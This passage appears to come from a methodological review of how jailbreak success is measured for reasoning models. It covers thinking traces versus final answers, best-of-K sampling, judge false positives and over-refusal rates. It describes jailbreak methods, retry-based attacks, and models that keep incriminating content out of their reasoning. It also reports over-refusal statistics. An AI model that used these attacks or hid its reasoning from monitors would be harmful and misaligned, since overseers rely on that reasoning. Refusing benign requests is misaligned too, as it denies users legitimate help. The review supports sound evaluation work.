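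Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, give a simple argument for the last of these. Suppose that at each step the chance of writing a harmful token is at least *p*, whatever came before. The chance that a trace of *L* tokens contains at least one is then

at least 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*L*</sup>.

With *p* at one in 10,000, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The assumption of a constant minimum risk is doubtful, since a model that has already decided to refuse may have almost no chance of writing anything harmful. But even without that assumption, the chance of harmful text can't fall as the trace gets longer, because later text doesn't remove what came earlier.

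Wu and colleagues tested this by controlling the length of thinking. They set budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens, cutting traces off at the limit or prompting the model to continue if it stopped early. When they judged only the final answers to harmful requests, more thinking made little difference, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of requests at every budget. But when they judged only the traces, robustness fell by 20% to 40% as the budget grew.

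Jiang and colleagues provide further evidence against the simple reading that length makes responses unsafe. They also found that unsafe responses tended to be longer than safe ones. But when they forced the distilled models to keep thinking, all six became safer on both StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak. The share of safe outputs rose from 55.3% to 86.9% for the 70B model on StrongREJECT, but only from 49.6% to 52.0% for the 7B model on WildJailbreak.

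### When a trace counts as harm

Evaluators should still consider the trace in some cases. Someone who can read all eight folds in the paper-boat trace can fold the boat, even if the final answer is a complete refusal. For a claim about misuse, a trace should count as harmful if the user can see it and could act on what it contains.

Whether users can see a model's reasoning depends on the product. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its traces. Published accounts of hosted models conflict, so an evaluator has to check the particular service. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningShield*, wrote that almost all reasoning models show users their full traces, and included Gemini and Claude models among them. Two months later, Wu and colleagues described hiding traces as common practice at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

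Hidden traces can also leak. Wu and colleagues cite a competition in which participants extracted the hidden reasoning of two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Those extractions required a separate attack, so an evaluator who counts hidden traces as harmful should include that attack in the threat model. Another exception is a model that can use tools while it thinks, because a harmful action in the trace takes effect whether or not anyone reads it.

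The second condition, usable content, rules out much of what a judge might flag. Li and colleagues classify traces as safe, potentially harmful or harmful. A potentially harmful trace hints at a method without the details needed to carry it out, while a harmful one gives specific instructions. If the paper-boat trace mentions only that the user wants a boat and that this would involve folding paper, it is only a hint. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found both kinds in traces that were less safe than their final answers. Some contained techniques that a malicious user could apply, followed by a refusal, while others contained only general information related to the request.

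The harmful share of a trace doesn't show whether a reader could use it. Eight complete folds for a paper boat would be a tiny share of a 10,000-token trace, but the reader could still make the boat. Such measures are more useful to developers who want to train the reasoning itself. *HarmThoughts* (2026), for instance, describes two outputs for the same request where the one labeled safer had a higher share of harmful reasoning steps, 62.5% against 41.7%.

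By these conditions, it is reasonable to count usable instructions in the traces of Yang's open models, because users can read those traces. The conclusion would then be that thinking exposes users to more harmful text. A score for the combined text can't show whether thinking also makes models give more harmful answers.

### Labelling the two texts separately

The *TRACE* benchmark has separate labels for the request, the reasoning trace and the final answer. It contains 5,000 outputs from Qwen3-8B, Gemma-4-E4B and a version of each edited to suppress refusals. Three other language models labelled the parts by majority vote. When human annotators relabelled 1,000 outputs, Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.84.

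In *TRACE*, 46% of the traces and 45% of the answers are unsafe. The share of outputs with an unsafe trace, an unsafe answer or both could therefore be anywhere from 46% to 91%, depending on how often the two occur in the same output. Calculating that share requires the labels for each output, as in Jiang and colleagues' tables.

Separate labels also show whether detectors judge traces and answers equally well. Across 18 detectors, the average F1 score, which reflects both missed harm and false alarms, was 70.5% on answers and 66.3% on traces. The best detector on traces, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, wrongly flagged 15.8% of safe traces and 14.8% of safe answers. If these errors were independent, and an output counted as harmful whenever either part was flagged, the detector would wrongly flag about 28% of outputs that were safe in both parts, compared with about 15% with thinking off. The real difference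 is probably smaller, since the features that mislead a detector in a trace often recur in the answer. But even a detector that is almost equally accurate on both can make a model look safer with thinking off, because there is no trace to flag wrongly.

### Rescoring saved outputs

An evaluator who has saved the outputs can separate these explanations without running the models again. The evaluator first splits each thinking output at the marker that ends the trace, setting aside any that hit the token limit before an answer. The same judge then scores the trace alone, the answer alone and the two together, with the original request each time. For outputs produced with thinking off, the judge scores only the answer. *One Model, Two Modes* (2026) uses the answer score to define the ASR in both modes.

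If an output counts as harmful when either part is, the gap between modes has two components:

measured gap = (harmful answers with thinking on − harmful answers with thinking off) + outputs with a harmful trace but a safe answer,

where each term is a share of requests. The first component is the change in the answers, and the second is what trace scoring adds. For Qwen3-8B under GCG on AdvBench, the ASRs of 0.8% and 9.2% correspond to about 4 and 48 requests. If 44 of the 48 flagged thinking outputs had harmful answers, nearly all of the increase would be in the answers. If only six did, nearly all of it would come from the traces.

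The combined score for the reasoning trace and the answer is worth keeping because it can differ from the separate scores. If a judge flags the combination but neither part alone, the trace may supply details that make a vague answer usable, or it may only make the judge more likely to flag the text. If a judge flags the answer alone but not the combination, warnings in the trace may have kept it from flagging harmful content. *SaFeR-VLM* (2025) scores the reasoning and the answer independently so that a safe answer can't cancel out harmful reasoning.

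Rescoring depends on the judge's accuracy on each part, so people should read a sample of the outputs, especially those where the scores differ. For Qwen3-8B under GCG, one person could read all 48 outputs.

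## Scoring only the answer, with thinking on and off

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, ran four open-weight models with thinking on and off. They removed the thinking traces and judged only the final answers, so harmful text in a trace couldn't raise the ASR. It may have done so in *The Cost of Thinking*.

Their 2,500 harmful prompts consist of 2,000 jailbreak-style prompts from WildJailbreak and 500 from FORTRESS, which experts wrote to cover national-security and public-safety risks. They left out easier lists because the safer models already refuse nearly everything on them. They also used 2,885 benign prompts, most chosen because they look harmful and can trigger refusals.

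Four classifiers vote on whether each answer is a refusal. An answer counts as a refusal if at least three classifiers label it one, so a 2–2 tie counts as compliance. The ASR here is therefore the share of harmful prompts that the model doesn't refuse, which is broader than the share that get a harmful answer.

The token limit can explain little of the result. Each model could think for up to 16,384 tokens, after which Ri and colleagues ended its reasoning and made it answer. This happened in at most 0.88% of outputs.

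### How many verdicts changed

Ri and colleagues sampled 32 outputs per prompt with thinking on and 32 with it off, and gave each prompt the majority label in each mode. Between 70% and 97% of prompts kept their label when thinking was on, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful or benign. Thinking made Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning more likely to comply and GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse.

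A majority label can stay the same even when the refusal rate changes a lot. If a model refuses a prompt in 1 of 32 outputs with thinking off and 16 of 32 with thinking on, the label is compliance both times because refusals are never a majority, but the chance that a single output complies falls from 97% to 50%. Ri and colleagues therefore also compared refusal rates directly and reached much the same conclusion, with Phi-4-Reasoning as a mild exception.

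Ri and colleagues treat thinking off as a thinking budget of zero. Apart from Qwen3-8B, the models normally think before every answer, so answering without thinking may be as unusual for them as an empty trace is for DeepSeek's distilled models. That is probably not the whole explanation, because when they cut traces to a fraction of their natural length, more thinking again tended to raise compliance in the same three models, while GPT-OSS-20B complied less. Forcing the models to think past their natural stopping point changed little.

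So many labels survive partly because the answer seems to be set early in the trace. Ri and colleagues kept the first 20% of a trace, sampled eight answers from that point and calculated 4*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of refusals. This equals 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree. The average was below 0.2, and a split of 95 to 5 would give 0.19. They could also predict the final outcome from the model's internal state at the first token of the trace, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The mode could still matter, because the model is already in thinking mode by that first token.

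### Why refusals of benign prompts belong beside the ASR

A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero but is useless. Ri and colleagues therefore also report the over-refusal rate, the share of benign prompts a model refuses. The table gives both rates with thinking on. The last column, calculated from them, is the share of harmful prompts refused minus the share of benign prompts refused.

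| Model | ASR | Over-refusal rate | Difference in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 6.0% | 7.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 21.2% | 8.2 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 38.5% | 14.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 44.9% | 28.6 |

The lower a model's ASR, the higher its over-refusal rate. GPT-OSS-20B is more cautious than the others, and the last column shows that it is also better at telling the two sets of prompts apart. It would still refuse nearly half of benign users on prompts like these.

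ASR alone can make a bad change look good because it doesn't measure over-refusal. SafePath, a defence that Ri and colleagues tested, starts the trace with a short reminder to think about safety. It cut Phi-4-Reasoning's ASR from 47.3% to 31.9% but raised over-refusal from 38.5% to 71.9%. The defended model therefore refused benign prompts slightly more often than harmful ones (71.9% compared with 68.1%).

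The effect of thinking should also be judged on both harmful and benign prompts. With thinking on, three of the four models gave more help with harmful prompts but refused fewer benign ones. Ri and colleagues conclude that thinking mostly moves a model along the trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and answering benign ones, and none of the four consistently improved at both.

Reporting both rates doesn't rule out judge error, though. If thinking leads a model to write more answers that offer a little help among many warnings, the four classifiers might split 2–2 more often, and the tie rule would count every tie as compliance. The ASR would then rise and over-refusal would fall, as they did for three of the models, even if the answers were no more helpful. Counting the ties in each mode would show how much this matters.

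### Four comparisons of thinking

Three other studies make similar comparisons. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* tested three sizes of Qwen3 with thinking on and off, using 2,000 harmful WildJailbreak prompts. Gao and colleagues did the same in SafeRBench with a wider range of Qwen3 sizes and 1,128 harmful queries. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025) compared three reasoning models with three non-reasoning models from the same families, using 35 attack probes from garak, a security testing toolkit.

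| Study | Models | Judge | Judged text | Sampling | Result with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ri and colleagues | Four open-weight models, each in both modes | Vote of four classifiers on refusal | Final answer | 32 outputs per prompt and mode | Three models comply more, GPT-OSS-20B refuses more |
| *When Models Outthink Their Safety* | Qwen3 8B, 14B and 32B, each in both modes | Llama Guard 3 | Probably the final answer | One output per prompt in its safety tests | More harmful answers at every size: 41.4% against 35.4% with thinking off for 8B, 35.6% against 32.3% for 14B, 41.5% against 30.9% for 32B |
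| Gao and colleagues | Qwen3 series, each in both modes | GPT-4o for risk and feasibility, a phrase list for refusals | Final answer | 1,128 queries at recommended settings | Riskier at 0.6B and 235B, safer at middle sizes |
| Krishna and colleagues | Three pairs of different models | garak | Not stated | Three outputs per probe | 42.51% for reasoning models, 45.53% for the others |

Only two of the four studies are fully clear about which text was judged. Ri and colleagues remove everything outside the final answer. SafeRBench also has measures that score the trace, but the three that Gao and colleagues use to compare modes (risk level, feasibility and refusal) apply only to the answer. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* judges the final response in its main analysis, but when it compares modes, it reports a rate of "harmful answers" without specifying which text Llama Guard classified.

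Krishna and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1 writes its reasoning between tags, but they don't say whether they removed the reasoning before scoring. If they left it in, the reasoning models' rates have the same problem as the scores in *The Cost of Thinking*.

Only Ri and colleagues tested both modes on benign prompts, so the other three results can't show whether thinking changed how well a model distinguished harmful requests from benign ones or just how willing it was to answer.

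### Disagreements the designs can explain

The small advantage for reasoning models in Krishna and colleagues is weak evidence about the effect of thinking. Their Llama pair is a 70B model from Meta and a 49B model from NVIDIA, and their Qwen pair is a coding model and a general reasoning model. These models differ in training, and in one case in size, as well as in whether they think. The direction of the difference also varies between pairs. Under TAP, an automated attack, the success rate was 3.7% for the non-reasoning DeepSeek model and 81.5% for the reasoning one, but in the Llama pair it was 48.1% for the non-reasoning model and 25.9% for the reasoning one.

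The overall average also depends on how many probes of each kind Krishna and colleagues included. Seventeen of the 35 are versions of a single role-play jailbreak. Weighting their seven attack categories equally gives averages of 45.1% for the reasoning models and 44.4% for the others, so the reasoning models do slightly worse.

Different judging criteria probably explain another gap. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B has an ASR of 85.7% on WildJailbreak in Ri and colleagues, which counts answers that don't refuse. Its harmful-answer rate is 41.4% in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, which counts answers that Llama Guard classifies as harmful. SafeRBench shows a similar gap between the two criteria. About 70% of Qwen3-8B's answers there contained no listed refusal phrase, but their average risk was only 10 on a scale of 0 to 100. So the two WildJailbreak figures don't contradict each other, and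 both studies found that thinking made this model comply more.

The studies also seem to disagree about what happens inside the trace. In most of the unsafe outputs that *When Models Outthink Their Safety* analysed, the model first recognised the harm and then overrode its own judgment, which suggests that its reasoning led it to comply. Ri and colleagues tested whether such changes of stance affect the answer by cutting each trace just before and just after a change and sampling 100 answers from each point. Between 71% and 92% of the changes, depending on the model, made no statistically significant difference. A trace can therefore look like a model changing its mind when the outcome was already nearly fixed. Resampling is the better evidence about cause, because *When Models Outthink Their Safety* classified what traces contained without testing what would have happened otherwise.

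### Disagreements that remain

The hardest conflict to explain is between the two studies of Qwen3. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* found more harmful answers with thinking on at 8B, 14B and 32B. Gao and colleagues found that thinking made mid-scale models safer. They don't define "mid-scale", but those three sizes fall between their small example (0.6B) and their very large one (235B). Both studies used the same thinking switch in the same models, and both appear to have scored only the answer, so trace scoring and differences between models don't explain the conflict well.

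Chance alone doesn't explain the increases either. If we treat the two modes as independent samples, each with one output for each of 2,000 prompts, the difference between them has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The 3.3-point increase at 14B barely exceeds this margin, but the 10.6-point increase at 32B far exceeds it.

The prompts may matter more. WildJailbreak disguises its harmful requests, whereas the SafeRBench queries seem to be mostly direct. Thinking might help a model recognise a direct request but also help it find a reason to accept a disguised one. With thinking on, Ri and colleagues measured an ASR for Qwen3-8B of 11.9% on AdvBench, a list of direct requests, and 85.7% on WildJailbreak. But they compared the two modes only on the harder prompts, so this explanation is still a guess.

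The difference in how harm is measured could also contribute. SafeRBench grades risk from 0 to 3, while Llama Guard only labels answers safe or unsafe. Suppose that with thinking off, 20 of 100 answers score 3 and the rest score 0, for an average of 0.6. With thinking on, 40 answers score 1 and the rest score 0, for an average of 0.4. The average risk has fallen, but the number of answers with some harm has doubled. This can't fully explain the difference, because Gao and colleagues also found more refusals with thinking on at the middle sizes. They detected refusals with a list of phrases, which can appear by chance in a long answer, although GPT-4o's risk grades moved in the same direction. Running both sets of prompts in both modes, with both judges, would separate these explanations.

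GPT-OSS-20B is a different kind of exception. It was tested with the same prompts, classifiers and number of samples as the three models that moved the other way, so these can't explain the difference. A classifier could still make different errors on different models, but the most likely cause is how developers trained the models. If so, there may be no general answer to whether thinking makes models safer, even with perfect classifiers.

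### How long the answers are

Even with the trace removed, the length of the final answer may depend on the mode, and the four studies report little about this. Ri and colleagues give limits for their outputs but no average answer lengths. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* gives average token counts only for science and mathematics questions. Gao and colleagues measure "response complexity", which combines the total length of a response with the length of its sentences. Across their 19 models, those with more complex responses tended to have somewhat lower answer risk (a rank correlation of −0.53). But the measure covers the whole response, and a pattern across models is weak evidence of how one model's two modes differ.

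Average answer length also needs careful reading because it depends on how often the model complies. If harmful answers averaged 600 tokens and all others averaged 50 in both modes, Qwen3-8B's overall average would be about 245 tokens with thinking off, where 35.4% of answers are harmful, and 278 with thinking on, where 41.4% are. The average would rise even though neither kind of answer had become longer. Reporting lengths separately for refusals and for answers that comply is more useful.

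Thinking may also change what the extra words are. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* found that models overrode their own judgment mostly by assuming that a warning would make a harmful answer acceptable, which accounted for more than 55% of such cases in every model. A warning makes an answer longer without making its instructions less usable, and a judge might wrongly treat it as a partial refusal. The study analysed these cases only with thinking on, so it doesn't show whether warnings are less common with thinking off.

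### What system cards report by mode

Developers are well placed to publish this comparison because they can run their own models at every setting. Their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, contain much of what readers need to interpret a score, but it is easy to lose track of whether thinking was on or off.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of harmful requests and jailbreaks but does not state the reasoning effort used, the setting that controls how much the model thinks. It compares Astra with earlier models but does not compare levels of effort. The card dates from September, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists newer documents, including an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra.

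OpenAI discloses more about scoring. It tests the model without the extra safeguards, such as classifiers, that protect the product. For difficult harmful requests, it reports the share of responses and actions that don't break its policies. For a fixed set of jailbreaks, it reports how often the model refuses unsafe assistance, with 95% confidence intervals. It doesn't say whether the graders of ordinary answers also see the reasoning. In tests where the model uses tools, the graders score its actions as well as its final response.

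OpenAI also plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and reports that Astra improves on its predecessors in both. An ASR alone can't provide this evidence. The comparison of jailbreak scores needs more caution because automated attackers wrote those prompts to defeat earlier models, so OpenAI says lower scores for those models are expected. A comparison of effort levels would have the same problem if the attackers had written their prompts against only one level.

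An earlier card, OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), gives GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.2 Thinking separate names. Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI systems, cites a score of 0.878 for Instant on OpenAI's version of the StrongREJECT jailbreak test in its *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment*. Separate scores help someone choose between the two, but if they also differ in training, the gap between their scores doesn't measure the effect of thinking, for the same reason as in Krishna and colleagues' pairs.

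Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 likewise covers both kinds of error, reporting high rates of harmless responses to single-message harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. The summary doesn't separate these results by thinking mode.

The case for publishing a separate score for the answer is growing stronger. OpenAI found that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information there. Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at controlling the contents of its thinking. If a model can keep harmful content out of its reasoning while giving a harmful answer, a score that combines the two could make the model look safer than it is.

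## Comparing one sample with the best of many

Success rates from two studies are not comparable if one sampled each request once and the other sampled it hundreds of times, even if both used the same judge and scored only final answers. Chouldechova and colleagues reanalysed a clear example from 2023, in which Huang and colleagues showed that changing a model's decoding settings could be enough to jailbreak it. On Llama 2 13B Chat, Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for GCG, then a leading attack, and concluded that their method was more effective.

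For GCG, Huang and colleagues ran the attack for 500 steps on each request, then sampled one output from the final prompt. For their own method, they sampled eight outputs under each of 49 decoding settings, or 392 outputs per request. A scoring model picked the most promising of the 392, and the judge decided whether it succeeded. GCG's 0.31 is therefore a single-sample success rate, while their own method's 0.89 is close to a best-of-392 rate. The two rates estimate different quantities, so they don't meet the first part of Chouldechova and colleagues' condition for a comparison.

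### What 392 tries can do

Suppose each output for a request succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One output fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *K* outputs fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>.

With *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392, the chance that every output fails is 0.99<sup>392</sup>, or about 0.02, so the chance of at least one success is about 0.98. A request that the model turns down 99 times out of 100 would almost always count as a success. If all requests were equally hard, a *p* below 0.006 would be enough to produce Huang and colleagues' 0.89.

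GCG isn't necessarily the better attack, because we don't know which would succeed more often with equal numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 tries too, by sampling outputs from 392 of the 500 prompts it produces as it runs.

### Why the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature

Chouldechova and colleagues also reran the decoding experiment on Llama 2, with the same 100 harmful requests. They sampled 49 outputs per request under each setting, which let them calculate a one-shot rate and a best-of-49 rate for the same setting. They also added two temperatures, 1.5 and 2.0, above the original maximum of 1.0. (Temperature controls how random each word choice is.)

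On the 13B chat model, the one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature. Most of the apparent benefit of changing the settings therefore came from making many varied attempts. The 7B chat model is a partial exception because its one-shot rate rose more clearly with temperature.

The one-shot and best-of-49 rates can move differently because requests differ in how likely they are to succeed. At a low temperature, the outputs for a request are nearly identical, so it succeeds almost every time or almost never, and more samples add little. At a higher temperature, Chouldechova and colleagues found that many requests became less likely to succeed, but a larger number went from almost no chance of success to a small one. These changes roughly cancel in the one-shot rate but not in the best-of-49 rate, where a request with a 5%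 chance per output has a 92% chance of at least one success.

The table shows three made-up sets of 100 requests with the same one-shot rate.

| Chance of success per output | One-shot rate | Best-of-49 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 requests always succeed, 80 never do | 20% | 20% |
| 20 requests at 90%, 40 at 5%, 40 at zero | 20% | 57% |
| All 100 requests at 20% | 20% | over 99.9% |

The first and last rows are the extremes. For a given one-shot rate, the best-of-*K* rate is lowest when each request either always succeeds or never succeeds, and highest when all requests are equally likely to succeed. Putting the average *p* into the formula therefore gives an upper limit on the best-of-*K* rate.

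Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied the same effect in jailbreak data on 159 requests from HarmBench. For any one request, the chance of failing on every try falls exponentially with the number of tries. Averaged over requests, that chance falls much more slowly for most models, because a few requests are very resistant. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Every request succeeded within the sampling budget, so there was no group of nearly impossible requests to slow the fall.

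Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used this spread to predict the best-of-1,000 rate. They estimated how success probabilities varied across requests from 100 tries per request, and their predictions had an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. *Escaping Alignment* disputes the exact shape of the curve they assume, but it too derives the shape from the spread across requests.

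### Rankings that change with K

Feng and colleagues also compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, using the same judge and the same requests. The attack with the lower one-shot success rate had the higher rate by 15 tries.

The same could happen with two inference modes. Suppose that with thinking off, a model always helps with 20 of 100 harmful requests and never with the rest. With thinking on, it has a 10% chance of helping each time it receives any of the 100 requests. Thinking then lowers the one-shot rate from 20% to 10%, but raises the best-of-10 rate from 20% to 65%. Whether thinking makes the model safer therefore depends on how many times an attacker can ask.

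The eight attacks in Nguyen and colleagues' main benchmark had different numbers of tries. DeepInception got one response per request, the low-resource language attack got one in each of four languages, and a rewriting attack could generate up to 25. The language attack had the highest success rate of the eight under keyword matching (96.0%) and the lowest under the prompted language model (2.7%). Its four tries helped under keyword matching because one response without a refusal phrase was enough to count as a success.

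In a follow-up on Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues gave DeepInception five responses instead of one and cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one. Both attacks then had at most five candidate responses per request. The prompted judge scored both versions.

| Attack | Original set-up | ASR | Revised set-up | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | One response | 32% | Five responses | 66% |
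| Rewriting | Five searches of up to five rounds | 64% | One search of up to five rounds | 16% |

Rewriting went from leading by 32 points to trailing by 50. Nguyen and colleagues warn that they can't attribute the whole reversal to the number of responses, because a single search also explores fewer kinds of prompt. The formula gives a rough estimate of how much the number of tries could explain. Five independent searches that each succeeded 16% of the time would succeed at least once 58% of the time, which is close to the original 64%. For DeepInception, five independent tries at 32% would give up to 85%. The actual figure was 66%, and one would expect such a shortfall if some requests were much harder than others. All four rates are imprecise because they come from only 50 requests with no repeat runs.

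### Asking the same question again

An attack that gets many tries should be compared with a baseline that gets as many. Chouldechova and colleagues point to a comparison of 17 jailbreaks that scored the attacks on the best of about 50 outputs but scored the plain requests on only one. When they sampled each plain request 50 times on Llama 2 7B Chat, at a temperature of 2.0, the ASR was 0.83. The best jailbreak in the comparison had scored 0.88 on that model, and most of the others had scored below 0.6.

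Different judges produced the 0.83 and 0.88 scores, so the two aren't strictly comparable. The requests also came from the list of 160 that included some ordinary questions. Still, a jailbreak that scores 0.6 with 50 tries hasn't been shown to beat simple repetition.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test on a different set of 50 requests, which were more clearly harmful. They sent each one to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times, with no attack and at a common default temperature of 0.8. In their main benchmark, where each plain request got one response from this model, none of the three judges had recorded a success.

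| Judge | One response | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 0% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Prompted language model | 0% | 50% |

The judges agreed perfectly on single responses but differed by up to 50 points on the best of 100. The keyword result means only that every request had at least one response without a listed refusal phrase, and some of the responses were incoherent text containing words from the request. An informal manual check estimated the true success rate at about 42%. This is weak evidence because it rests on one author's subjective judgment, but it suggests that repeated sampling got harmful answers from a model that had seemed to refuse everything.

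### How false positives accumulate

Each extra output gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If a model never helps with a request, and the judge wrongly flags each harmless output with probability FPR, independently, then

chance of at least one false success = 1 − (1 − FPR)<sup>*K*</sup>.

A judge with an FPR of 1% will mark at least one of 100 harmless outputs as a success 63% of the time. The table shows the ASR each judge would give a model that never produced harmful outputs.

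| FPR | 1 output | 10 outputs | 100 outputs | 392 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 98% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% | 100% |

An FPR of 5%, like gpt-5-mini's in *Blind, Not Weak*, would make a best-of-100 rate meaningless if the errors were independent.

A judge's errors on the same request usually aren't fully independent. A model's refusals of a request tend to look alike, so a judge that gets one right will probably get the others right too. If a judge flagged every output for one harmless case in a hundred and none for the rest, its false success rate would stay at 1% however many outputs it scored. The 63% is the most that an average FPR of 1% can produce when errors within each request are independent. The effect can still be large in practice. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human checks removed the apparent lead of a best-of-*N* attack.

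The harmful outputs a judge misses matter less as *K* grows. Suppose a model helps with a request half the time and the judge catches only half of the harmful outputs. The judge then flags a quarter of all outputs, but it flags at least one of ten outputs 94% of the time. A large *K* makes a low TPR matter less and magnifies the effect of even a small FPR, so judge error tends to inflate a best-of-*K* ASR.

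The false successes also come disproportionately from the requests that a model handles best. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer half the time to 40 of 100 requests and never to the other 60, and the judge has a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 1%. With one output per request, the expected ASR is 20.8%, close to the true 20%. With 100 outputs per request, the true best-of-100 rate is 40%, but the expected ASR is 78%. The 40 vulnerable requests succeed within the first few tries, and almost every new success after that is false.

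Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found this pattern in programming tasks in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They sampled solutions until one passed a basic set of tests, then checked it with a more thorough set. Tasks that needed more tries tended to be harder, and their accepted solutions were more likely to be wrong. Weaker models also produced more false positives than stronger ones. If the same holds for jailbreaks, the safest models would have the most inflated best-of-*K* rates.

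Judge error could also affect the temperature result. Chouldechova and colleagues deliberately treated the judge as perfect in that part of their analysis, but a judge with an FPR of 1% would also produce a small chance of success on nearly every request. High temperatures also make incoherent outputs more likely, and Huang and colleagues had already found that their judge flagged some responses consisting only of special tokens, which they filtered out. The spread of probabilities explains why the best-of-49 rate rose, but someone would have to read the flagged outputs to find out how much of the rise came from harmful responses.

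### When the FPR depends on length

Suppose none of a model's answers is harmful, but a judge has an FPR of 1% on the short answers the model writes with thinking off and 2% on the longer answers it writes with thinking on. The difference in measured success rate between the modes then depends heavily on *K*.

| Outputs per request | Thinking off | Thinking on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 1 point |
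| 10 | 10% | 18% | 9 points |
| 100 | 63% | 87% | 23 points |
| 392 | 98% | 100% | 2 points |

Using the same *K* in both modes doesn't remove the length bias. With one output, the bias would be too small for most studies to distinguish from noise. With 100, it looks like a serious safety problem caused by thinking. With 392, it nearly disappears again because both rates are close to their maximum, which would also hide most of any real difference.

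Length can also affect which outputs count as successes within a single mode. Suppose 90% of harmless outputs are short, with a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.5%, and 10% are long, with an FPR of 5.5%. The overall FPR is 1%, but the long outputs produce more than half of the false successes. An evaluator who looked only at the flagged outputs would find them unusually long and might conclude that long answers are dangerous.

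### Attackers can retry

Real attackers don't stop at one refusal. Feng and colleagues argue that the success rate at a large *N* measures risk more faithfully than the one-shot rate, because attackers can automate thousands of parallel tries. Based on tests in which attackers tried to hijack AI agents, NIST, the US standards agency, similarly advises that testing attacks over multiple attempts may give more realistic results. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) found in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* that adding repeated sampling to existing attacks raised their success rates by up to 37%, and that testing only a model's single most likely output overestimates its robustness.

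The reply is right that a best-of-*K* rate is a legitimate estimand, and for an attacker who can retry easily and recognise a useful answer, it is a better one than the one-shot rate. Chouldechova and colleagues object to comparing it with a different estimand. Comparing two best-of-*K* rates makes sense if both use the same *K* and the study reports its value.

*K* should count different attempts. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a test that made 100 draws per request with the same prompt, the same random seed and a temperature of zero, which amounted to repeating one attempt. It recommends reporting the share of distinct responses among the draws, which was 0.97 to 1.00 in its main experiments.

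Attackers can also vary an attack's settings. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested an attack called PAIR on Mistral-7B with nine combinations of settings. The best combination had an ASR of 69% and the average was 40%, but 88% of requests succeeded under at least one. They recommend reporting all three figures, since even the best combination's ASR understates how often someone who tries several can succeed. However, the 88% figure requires a more accurate judge than the 69% does, because the judge has more chances to mistake a failed attempt for a success when each request is tried under every combination.

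Attacks that sample the same number of outputs may not cost the same. Nguyen and colleagues note that attacks also differ in their use of helper models, other computation and response length. If outputs with thinking on are ten times as long, an attacker who pays by the token gets 100 tries with thinking off for the price of ten with it on. Matching *K* compares the modes at an equal number of requests, so comparing them at an equal budget requires matching tokens instead.

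A study that saves all its outputs doesn't have to choose one *K* in advance. If the judge flags *c* of the *M* outputs saved for a request, the chance that a random selection of *K* of them includes at least one flagged output is

1 − C(*M* − *c*, *K*) / C(*M*, *K*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With five flagged outputs among 100, the one-shot figure is 5% and the best-of-10 figure is 42%. Averaging over requests gives the whole curve from one output to *M*, for each mode. Many attacks instead stop at the first output that the judge flags. That saves computing time, but if a person later finds that the flagged output was harmless, there are no further outputs to show whether the attack would have worked on the next try.

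## How automated judges score longer answers

In a best-of-100 comparison with invented error rates, a judge whose false-positive rate doubles on long answers can make thinking look dangerous. Among real judges, some score longer text as more harmful, some score it as less harmful, and several barely change their scores when only the length changes. The findings depend heavily on whether the study kept the content the same while changing the length.

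### Measuring length bias at a fixed level of harm

A judge has no length bias if, for outputs with any given level of harm *h*,

average score (*h*, long) = average score (*h*, short).

For a judge that only answers yes or no, this means its true positive rate and false positive rate are each the same for long and short outputs.

Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, use a simple measure for judges that choose between two answers:

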